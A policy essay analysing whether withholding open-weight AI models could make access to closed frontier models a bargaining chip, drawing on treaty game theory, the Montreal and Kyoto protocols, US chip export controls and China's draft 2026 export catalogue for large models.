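An unreleased model improves the offer only if the provider lets governments that sign use it before anyone else, much as Anthropic did with its chosen defenders. That could make the offer much better than one based on any model on general sale. But a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell will probably be reluctant to give it to dozens of foreign governments, so the models furthest ahead of free ones may also be the hardest to include in a bargain.

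### How long one offer stays ahead

An access offer starts with a particular closed model, which keeps its advantage until a free model catches up. On the composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept its lead for about seven months, from its release in May 2024 until DeepSeek V3 nearly matched it in December. On Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5 kept its lead for at most 148 days and Fable 5.1 for only 64, because Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 and matched Fable 5.1 on the same day. A government that had signed up for Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about two months of access to a better model than any it could download for free.

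Older models are even less useful to a negotiator. Justen suggests sharing models one to three generations old. If a generation means one numbered version, the best model on offer in December 2026 would have been Fable 5.1, which scored no better than a free model. Fable 5, two versions back, was level with Amazon's open-weight Ergo. The lag is probably longer in hacking, so a slightly older model might still be worth having there.

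A provider would therefore have to promise a continuing supply of new models, each delivered soon after release. That would keep a signatory three to seven months ahead of the free models. If value grows by 2 points a month, as in the earlier examples, the signatory gains 6 to 14 points by joining. This might be enough to persuade it to accept incident reporting or basic security rules, but not to make a concession worth 30 points, such as giving up large-scale AI development.

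Raschka's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the gap would widen if only some developers withheld their models. If Chinese developers had withheld their recent models and nothing else had changed, the best free model in December 2026 would have been Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind instead of 93. The gap would have doubled from about 6 points to 12. If only American developers had withheld theirs, the gap would not have changed, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been free.

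These lags apply only to states that can run the best free model, and many can't. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it needs about three terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. A ministry with a few ordinary machines may therefore be up to a year behind, and a hosted frontier model would be worth more to it as long as it couldn't rent computing power elsewhere.

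Delays on the recipient's side also matter. If a government takes six months to approve a new model for official use, and free models are four months behind, it could have downloaded an equivalent two months before the approved model goes into use.

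## Free-riding and minimum-participation conditions

A state that can no longer download one developer's models will turn to the next best free model. If that model is nearly as good, the developer will have given up its users for almost no gain to the negotiator.

### Why one developer's restraint may achieve nothing

In this example, three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are each about to release an open-weight model. Ash's would be worth 80 to a typical state, Birch's 78 and Cedar's 60. The free models already available are worth 50. As before, the state would get a closed model worth 100 and give up 30 through the concession, so it signs only if the best free model is worth 70 or less.

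| Who withholds | Best free model | Lead of the closed model | Does the state sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | No |
| Ash | 78 | 22 | No |
| Birch | 80 | 20 | No |
| Birch and Cedar | 80 | 20 | No |
| Ash and Cedar | 78 | 22 | No |
| Ash and Birch | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| All three | 50 | 50 | Yes |

If only Ash stops releasing open-weight models, the value of the state's fallback falls by 2. If only Birch stops, it doesn't change. If both stop, it falls by 20 and the state signs. If Cedar then stopped too, it would fall by another 10. The negotiator doesn't need that further drop to get the signature but would welcome it afterwards, because inspectors would have to catch only 60% of cheats instead of 75%.

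The real market is just as crowded near the top. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, each from a different Chinese developer. If one of the four developers stopped releasing open weights, most governments could switch to another's models without losing much.

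Developers that keep releasing open models also gain customers from those that stop. Suppose users of open models pay the developers $1 billion a year for hosting and support, of which Ash gets $500 million, Birch $400 million and Cedar $100 million. If Ash withholds its model, most of its customers move to Birch, whose income rises to, say, $850 million, while Cedar's rises to $150 million. If Birch then withholds its model too, Cedar gets the whole $1 billion. Cedar therefore earns more from publishing each time a rival stops. Some customers would pay for a closed model rather than use Cedar's weaker one, so Cedar would actually get less than $1 billion, but still far more than it earns now.

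In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it as offering borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Z.ai must have been planning its release already, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to train, but it quickly used Anthropic's restriction as a selling point.

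*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's decision to lift the order three weeks later showed how hard it is to restrict one developer while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. Those alternatives may partly explain the decision, but it came after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, so competition may not have been the deciding factor.

### A weakest-link problem

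In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount provided isn't always the sum of the contributions. Under what Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall, where water comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest is. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

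Open-release restraint follows the weakest-link rule. Each developer contributes the distance it leaves between its own free model and the closed one, and the state's gain from signing depends on the smallest of these distances:

F − O = 100 − max(80, 78, 60) = min(20, 22, 40) = 20

A factory owner can reduce pollution by acting alone, whereas a developer that stops releasing open-weight models alone may do nothing to help the access bargain. If Ash, Birch and Cedar were factories emitting 80, 78 and 60 tonnes a year, Ash could cut the total from 218 tonnes to 138 by closing.

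Hirshleifer's main result is that people provide too little of most public goods, but the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because nobody can contribute less and rely on others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

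This result depends on the weakest link suffering along with everyone else, as a family does when it neglects its stretch of the sea wall and gets flooded. But a developer that keeps releasing open-weight models after its rivals stop gains their customers.

Suppose Ash and Birch could each earn $600 million a year by selling their new models as closed services, but only if nobody gives away a comparable model. If somebody does, the closed service earns nothing. Their yearly incomes, in millions of dollars, would be:

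| | Birch publishes | Birch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ash publishes | Ash 500, Birch 400 | Ash 850, Birch 0 |
| Ash withholds | Ash 0, Birch 850 | Ash 600, Birch 600 |

Ash and Birch face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn more if both withheld than if both published, but each earns more by publishing whatever the other does, so both publish.

The problem would be much easier if closed sales were worth $900 million to each of them. Ash would then want to withhold if it expected Birch to, and publish if it expected Birch to publish. They would only need to reassure each other. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett stresses that governments can solve coordination problems like this one without enforcement, but a prisoner's dilemma needs it, and no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries.

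### How a minimum-participation condition works

Many treaties bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them. To see why this might help, imagine ten countries around a polluted lake. Cleaning up its own waste costs a country 3 and gives every country on the lake, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country will clean up alone, because it would pay 3 to gain 1. If six clean up, each of them gains 6 − 3 = 3, and each of the other four gains 6 for doing nothing.

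If one of the six members left and the other five carried on cleaning, it would get a benefit of 5 at no cost instead of a net gain of 3, so each member has a reason to leave. But if the treaty binds only while it has at least six members, the cleaning stops when one leaves. A member that left would then get nothing, so it stays.

*International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes how the minimum-participation condition affects each country considering joining. The first five countries to ratify give up nothing and gain nothing, because the treaty doesn't bind them yet. When a sixth ratifies, the treaty binds it and the other five.

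Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why countries would accept a minimum-participation rule. In their model, countries first agree on the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The minimum sustains a coalition of some, but not all, of the countries. The model also explains why countries that don't intend to sign still agree to the rule. In the lake example, the four outsiders gain twice as much as the members, so they have good reason to vote for it.

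The threat to stop may be a bluff. If one of the six countries left, the other five would still gain 2 each by cleaning up, so they would probably carry on and the country that left would free-ride. The IPCC considers such threats not credible in the vast majority of cases. It adds that treaties usually attract more members than the minimum. If a treaty has eight members and a minimum of six, any one can leave without stopping it. In that case, the condition may help countries act together but not deter any of them from staying out.

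In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concludes from two models that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The prospects look better for an agreement on open-weight models, since only a handful of developers release anything near the frontier.

### What Montreal had and Kyoto lacked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known success of a minimum-participation condition. Article 16, as published by UNEP, required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The treaty therefore could not start with only many small consumers or only a few large ones. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

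Countries that stayed out also faced trade restrictions. Article 4 of the protocol required members to ban imports from nonmembers, first of the chemicals within a year and later of products that contained them. Members also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to nonmembers and stop offering new subsidies for such exports. They could exempt a nonmember from the import bans if it obeyed the same limits as members and supplied data to prove it.

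One aim of these trade measures was to stop manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Another was to persuade those countries to join. Brack's work on the protocol's trade rules reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. Developing countries also got extra time to comply, and money from a special fund. The IPCC notes that experts widely credit the combination of trade measures and money for the treaty's nearly universal membership.

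Barrett argues that trade sanctions turn joining into a coordination problem, even though cutting the chemicals is still a prisoner's dilemma. Once a large enough group of countries trades only among its members, the rest would rather join.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had a minimum-participation condition, but no trade measures comparable to Montreal's. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett concludes that Kyoto's condition did little to change behaviour. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target. Europe's earlier conditional offers also had little effect. In 1992 it proposed a carbon tax if other rich countries adopted one, and dropped the idea when they refused. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, and eventually agreed to 8%.

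A promise to act if others act is therefore probably not enough by itself. Montreal's two-thirds rule would also suit open weights poorly. The ozone layer benefits when two-thirds of consumers cut back, even if the rest don't. But if developers responsible for two-thirds of downloads stopped publishing, every state could still fall back on a good model from the remaining third.

### A conditional pledge for open weights

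A pledge suited to this problem would have to include every developer close enough to the frontier to matter. Suppose each member promises not to publish a model less than fifteen months behind the frontier. The promise takes effect once every developer within fifteen months of the frontier has joined, and it lapses if any of them publishes such a model. Value grows by 2 points a month, as in the earlier examples, so Ash is ten months behind, Birch eleven and Cedar twenty. Ash and Birch must therefore join for the pledge to take effect, but Cedar need not.

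If Ash joins first, it can keep publishing and earning $500 million until Birch also joins, so joining early costs it nothing. If Birch refuses, Ash keeps publishing and Birch earns $400 million. If Birch joins, both withhold and earn $600 million each. Birch therefore joins, since it can no longer earn $850 million by publishing while Ash withholds.

The threat to resume publishing is also more credible here than the threat to stop cleaning the lake, because the five remaining countries would still benefit from cleaning up. Once Birch has published a model worth 78, Ash's restraint gains it nothing and widens the gap by only 2 points, so Ash would almost certainly start publishing again. The weakest-link rule that makes restraint fragile also makes this kind of pledge more believable. However, a company like Anthropic can't threaten to resume publishing its frontier weights, because it keeps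 them private anyway.

After the pledge takes effect, a developer might still break it for a quick profit. Suppose Ash would need six months to respond to a release by Birch. In those months, Birch would earn $125 million more than by keeping the pledge. After that, it would earn $400 million a year instead of $600 million, so it would lose the gain within another eight months. Ash has more reason to break the pledge. It would gain the same $125 million but then lose only $100 million a year, so the gain would take fifteen months to disappear. That is a long time in AI, and a company running out of money might not look that far ahead.

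Governments would probably have to turn the pledge into law, since a private pact between competitors risks antitrust lawsuits. This could simplify the negotiation, because Amazon, which publishes Ergo, and the four Chinese developers behind Hedlin's examples answer to just two governments. But Webster (2026) wrote in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control.

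### How the pledge could fail

The pledge takes effect only if every developer near the frontier signs, so each has a veto. Ash would gain $100 million a year from the pledge, so if Birch is the last to sign, it can demand most of that money in return. With ten developers instead of two, each would want to sign last, and the talks might never end.

After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. They got it and joined, but the treaty then required less of them. A developer with a veto over the pledge could ask for a similar concession, such as an exemption for its next model. Negotiators could lower the minimum so that no single developer can block the pledge, but the developer they leave out may be the one whose open-weight model countries would fall back on.

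New developers are a slower threat. Cedar stays outside the pledge and collects the whole $1 billion. If the extra money lets it improve by 3 points a month while the frontier improves by 2, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30 in ten months. Cedar is then fifteen months behind the frontier, and the others must either bring it in or let the pledge lapse. Cedar will be in a strong position to set its terms for joining.

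Scher and colleagues expect the same problem in their proposal to halt development altogether. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Catching up could take less time for open weights, since a newcomer can start from a published base model, as Rio did.

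Developers can also move. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they control exports of arms and technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. When one country tightened its controls, spyware companies relocated, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Breaking a pledge not to release open-weight models does more lasting harm than breaking a pollution treaty, because a developer can't retrieve a model it has published, whereas a country can close a banned chemical plant it has reopened. Even if everyone returned to the pledge immediately, developers of closed models would need months to rebuild their lead. If the published model could help someone build a biological weapon, that danger would remain however long they waited.

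The punishment makes this worse. When Ash publishes, Birch responds by publishing too, so one dangerous release could lead to several. A safety-minded negotiator might prefer a pledge under which Birch suspends only part of its restraint, though a milder punishment deters less.

The agreement's drafters would have to decide whether publishing stolen weights counts as a release. If it does, a hacker could end the agreement, but if it doesn't, a developer could leak its own model and blame hackers.

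The members could also disagree about who is near the frontier. A rule covering developers within six months of the frontier would have included DeepSeek based on its own figures for V4 Pro but excluded it based on CAISI's. Developers might deliberately underperform on the tests to stay outside the pledge until they were ready to publish. The Montreal Protocol avoided most of these problems by using consumption in a past year, which nobody could change. A ranking of AI developers from even one year ago would be too outdated to use, so whatever threshold the pledge used, it would need a standing body to keep measuring.

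### Rewards and penalties for holdouts

Without a conditional pledge, Birch earns $250 million a year more by publishing than by joining Ash in holding back. Rewards and penalties that together are worth more than that would remove its financial incentive to publish. Cedar would need far more, because it would be giving up a $1 billion market and its weaker model might not sell at all as a closed service.

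Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to states outside their agreement, then imposing economic sanctions and visa bans if necessary. These measures are for states, but governments have more specific options for individual developers.

The simplest way to get developers to stop releasing open-weight models is to pay them. But the price rises as the agreement succeeds, because the last developer still publishing has the most to lose by stopping. Payments would also attract newcomers, since a company with no plans to publish a model could announce some in order to collect. Barrett argues that payments achieve virtually nothing by themselves when an agreement still needs credible enforcement. Under the Montreal Protocol, they mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for poor countries' cuts.

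Governments could also buy AI services only from developers that join. This would cost taxpayers little, and it might work well on a company like Amazon or Alibaba, which has a large cloud business to protect. It would put less pressure on a small laboratory with few government customers. Governments would have to stop their own departments from downloading models from developers that don't join, because departments could otherwise keep using those models without paying the developer.

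Limits on cloud hosting would reach more users, because the largest open models don't fit on ordinary servers. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. It was also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict its imports from the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

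A hosting ban could make Moonshot's model nearly worthless to a state with no large servers of its own, even without Moonshot's agreement. But that state could rent servers from a cloud company the ban doesn't cover, and the ban would barely affect a state with its own data centre.

Punishing a developer for refusing a pledge would also need a new legal justification. MacCarthy explains that officials had suggested restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the companies behind the July open letter replied that most large developers use distillation and that the government should address actual misappropriation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Retaliation for distillation would not justify punishing a developer that publishes its own work, because that developer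 has not stolen anything.

Penalties deter only if the country threatening them would carry them out. Barrett gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002 and kept after losing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before Europe had to act. The WTO's rules allowed the European tariffs, and everyone expected Europe to impose them. A threat to ban the hosting of Chinese models would be less believable, because the ban would hurt American businesses that use those models, and the signatories of the July letter would probably fight it.

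### Which chokepoints export controls can reach

Chips may give governments more influence over holdouts than any of these measures. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes this as a shift from strict exclusion to "managed access". The memo doesn't discuss open-weight models, but a government that decides case by case could in principle approve chips for developers that withhold their weights and refuse them to the rest.

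Chinese developers need foreign chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that weak domestic chipmaking leaves China dependent on foreign cloud computing. But it also found that Chinese companies lawfully buy advanced chips in large volumes and use cloud services to get around export controls. A developer that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to import them, so the threat would be much stronger if Congress restricted remote access. IST reports that Congress has shown growing interest in doing so.

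Some analysts doubt that chip controls can hold for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it and that "any single point of control will be circumvented". American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that allies apply the rules inconsistently and that the controls cost American companies money.

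Rewarding developers with chips is risky because a developer can use them to train a better model, then break its pledge and publish it. Sending chips to other countries can cause a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that many businesses and governments prefer open models, and that most of the best ones are Chinese, so extra chips abroad may lead to more use of Chinese models.

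In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues that the controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Washington can put pressure on a foreign holdout mostly before the developer publishes its model. The developer may need American chips or rented computing power for training, and it may want to distil answers from American closed models. Washington can try to restrict all of these, but access to closed models is difficult to police by country. The Atlantic Council notes that developers in China have reportedly distilled Anthropic's models through subsidiaries in Singapore.

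Governments have very little control over a model once its weights are published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Gomes's paper, describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that covered some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. Even without that exclusion, officials could have pressured cloud companies that host a published model commercially, but not a ministry that runs it on its own servers.

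A government that wants to use these controls against a holdout therefore has to act early. Refusing chips to a developer that has just released a model may discourage its next release, but the released model stays freely available. A developer that already has enough chips for its next model can ignore the threat for a while.

Just Security objects more broadly that export controls can delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads in AI, now that developers everywhere build on open models. For an access bargain, though, a delay may be enough. In the earlier example, controls that set every holdout back by five months would widen the closed model's lead from 20 points to 30, and the state would sign.

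## Whether China would hold back its own open models

Beijing can tell Chinese developers what they may publish, whereas Washington can only put pressure on them from outside, by refusing them chips or threatening the companies that host their models. Beijing's choice matters a great deal to an access bargain because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. By Raschka's figures, the best free model in December 2026 would have been almost twice as far behind the frontier if Chinese developers had kept their recent models private.

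Since DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing would make its AI companies stop releasing open models. The companies kept releasing them, as Webster points out. But in June 2026 officials began private talks about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported on 8 July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that one option was to bar public release.

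### What the draft catalogue would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it. Twenty-three are in AI, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The government would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

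A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) takes from the announcement's annex:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model's training data can also bring it under the rules, whatever its size. Models trained on what China calls "important data" and offered as a service would need a licence, and the government would ban the export of models trained on "core data".

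In a question-and-answer session published by CCTV News (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that what counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. If a model meets one of the three tests, the ministry's treatment of it would depend on how it reaches foreign users.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | Outside the controls |
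| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud overseas | Automatic licence available |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

Most of this table follows the logic of conditional access. A Chinese company can cut off an online service at any time, so the ministry doesn't require a licence for one. It wants to approve deals that give a foreign customer a copy of the model. Open release is the exception, because it gets the lightest treatment of anything that needs a licence even though nobody can take back a published model. The spokesperson explained this by saying that China wants to support open-source AI and that companies will in effect be able to export as soon as they file.

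Public weights are exempt, so Beijing can control a model's weights only until they are released. A developer that improves a published model would presumably need another licence for the new weights, because those aren't public yet.

### Which models would cross the line

The ministry hasn't named any models, but Rong (2026) applies the tests to several well-known ones in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects the rules to have no real effect on the published versions of the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models, because they are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so that exemption doesn't cover it.

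The training test would probably cover very few models for now. Its threshold is a hundred times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If Epoch's estimates are right, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, and even OpenAI's GPT-5 would have fallen short. The parameter test covers more models but is easy to avoid, since a developer can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion.

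That leaves the ranking, which adjusts automatically as models improve and stops restricting a model once enough better ones are released. Suppose a Chinese model with 1.5 trillion parameters enters the rankings in sixth place, and other developers release one better model a month. After five months it is eleventh, and its developer can export it without a licence. A rule that delayed open release until then would hold the model back for five months, much less than the fifteen-month lag in the earlier example. Larger models would stay restricted regardless of age unless the ministry took them off the list, as it has promised to do with outdated technologies.

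None of the three tests measures how dangerous a model is. A model with two trillion parameters can be useless for building a weapon. Other parts of the draft do address danger. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. It isn't clear whether either entry would cover a general model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3.

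For an access bargain, tests of size and rank are more useful than tests of danger because they also catch the harmless but valuable models that developers must withhold for the bargain to work. The draft would only have to change how it treats such models when a developer wants to publish them.

### What companies have had to do so far

Since 16 October, the announcement has required companies to register on a ministry website before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The ministry asks who will receive the technology, in which country, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. These questions are hard to answer for a model that anyone in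 the world can download for free.

DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week. They then published models and licensed them overseas, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is China's "AI Ban" About?* (2026), an article from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account also said that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", as translated in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner.

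The registrations changed less than some headlines implied. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. Registration also isn't a licence, so completing it doesn't show how officials would handle a licence application. An account linked to state television had an obvious reason to pick two success stories in a week when investors were worried about a ban.

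Better evidence came on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has three trillion parameters, well over the threshold, so Moonshot presumably had to register the release. Beijing allowed the release nineteen days after the new system started, even though this was the obvious model to choose if it had wanted to use the system to hold back a leading open model.

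### A filing duty or a power to stop releases

The draft could mean either that Beijing intends to keep its policy of openness and is only adding some paperwork, or that it is setting up the procedures it would need to end that policy.

The paperwork reading fits what officials have done so far. In the summer they discussed barring public release, but by October they had chosen something close to the mildest option for open models. They also seem to have listened to the industry. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the technical limits after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The ministry insists that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

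Other observers see the start of a larger change. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, says the draft signals a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. Two weeks before the announcement, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle position in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of models now but is making clear that it can.

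Yuyuan Tantian's own article supports Thorbecke. Most of it is reassurance, but it also says the system will let regulators identify and cut off technology transfers that could endanger national security. It says the larger aim is to turn control over technology exports into a national capability that officials can use precisely.

Beijing could already stop a deal it disliked. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus called off the deal in August. Rong thinks the affair helped push China towards formal export controls on AI.

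But officials had months to stop the Manus sale, and they might not have that long to stop an open release. A government that might someday want to stop a release has to know about it beforehand. Registration provides that notice with little burden on companies, and it solves the one practical problem Beijing would otherwise have.

The licence matters more than the registration because a company would need the state's permission to publish a model above the line, which it doesn't need now. Little would change as long as that permission is automatic. But the ministry could start refusing it just by moving new open releases from the automatic list to the ordinary one, and it has said that it will keep adjusting the catalogue. Even without that move, officials could presumably block a release under the draft's existing terms if they decided that the developer had trained the model on core data.

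The draft makes a Chinese promise to hold back its models more believable, though it doesn't show that China will hold them back. Before October, Beijing would have had to create a way to keep such a promise, but once the catalogue is final, it could do so by editing it.

### Why Beijing and its companies publish

Beijing benefits a lot from open models. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called in a Shanghai speech for more encouragement of open-source AI and described the moment as a "rare, historic opportunity", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. In the same speech, Xi also warned about how fast AI is advancing.

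Much of the official case concerns developing countries. A 2025 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, called for helping countries in the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities, and state media often repeat the point, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Chinese writers also present strong open-weight models as a "digital public good". Jamestown cites an article by the academic Zhang Huibin that is more explicit about the conditions attached to this offer. But it's hard to attach conditions to a file that anyone can download, so they would have to apply to something else, such as training or cloud services.

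Openness also lets China contrast itself favorably with the United States. Yuyuan Tantian accuses Washington of sorting countries by political camp and points to Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies that controls the AI supply chain. It also argues that publishing weights lets many more researchers and governments look for dangers and build safety tools, because testing a model costs far less than training one. It concludes that the American assumption that AI is safe only in a few hands is breaking down. If Beijing then stopped publishing weights, it would have to explain why it now shared that assumption.

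Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Luong notes that most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors for their high-end products, which has helped them quickly win users around the world. A free model is also effective advertising for a company that few foreign customers had heard of two years ago.

China's reasons for releasing open models could weaken. Stanford HAI found that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models, and that nothing guaranteed it would continue. The ministry's spokesperson warned that criminals or hostile groups could use some AI technologies to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. A freely available hacking model threatens Chinese hospitals as much as American ones. Open models also become less useful as advertising once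 their developers are well known.

China also has a diplomatic reason to hold back its open models. The ministry promises extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need the technology for training, joint projects or writing common rules. This looks like a modest access bargain, with China as the provider. Free Chinese models weaken this bargain just as they weaken an American one, so if Beijing wanted to make membership more valuable, it would have the same motive as Washington to hold back open models. Rong already describes the export list as a way for China to establish bargaining chips in international talks on AI.

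### Companies that close their models by choice

Some Chinese companies keep their best models, such as ERNIE 5.0, private without any order from Beijing. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and claimed it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba didn't publish the weights. The launch came a month after the draft catalogue, but a commercial motive for withholding the weights is at least as likely as a regulatory one. Under the draft, Alibaba could sell access to Qwen4-Max through its cloud without a licence and publish the weights with an automatic one, so it has little regulatory reason to prefer secrecy.

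Investors will probably push other companies the same way. Rong reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to an expected 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), and that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Investors will want to know why a company gives away its most valuable product. The company can answer that free models bring in paying customers, and MiniMax, which is already listed in Hong Kong, still publishes some of its models. But that answer is harder to defend once the company has a model that people would pay a lot for.

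Alibaba's restraint, like Ash's in the earlier example, does almost nothing for an access bargain, because governments can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Beijing could stop every Chinese company's open releases at once, so a change in the catalogue would matter much more than a change in any one company's strategy.

### What a Chinese stop would do for an access bargain

An American-led bargain might fail even if China stopped publishing weights, because the draft leaves online services outside the controls. A government that lost access to new Chinese weights could still rent the same models from a Chinese company.

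Suppose, as before, that access to an American model is worth 100 to a state but requires a concession that leaves it 30 worse off. The best free Chinese model is worth 80. The same model as a hosted service is worth 75, because the supplier can cut off access. The best free model from anywhere else is worth 60.

| What China does | The state's best alternative | American offer, minus the concession | Does the state sign? |
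|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | 80 (free Chinese model) | 70 | No |
| Offers only a hosted service, with no conditions | 75 (hosted Chinese model) | 70 | No |
| Offers only a hosted service, for the same concession | 60 (free model from elsewhere) | 70 | Yes |

In the second case, China holds back its open models, as supporters of restraint ask, but the American offer still fails. The bargain works only if China also asks for something in return for access to its hosted models. Chinese restraint is therefore much more useful to Washington as part of a joint agreement than on its own.

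China would do badly in the third case. Its hosted model would be worth 45 after the concession, against 70 for the American one, so every state that signed would choose the American model. As long as Chinese models lag behind American ones, one of their main attractions is that they come without conditions. Beijing would give up that advantage and get nothing in return.

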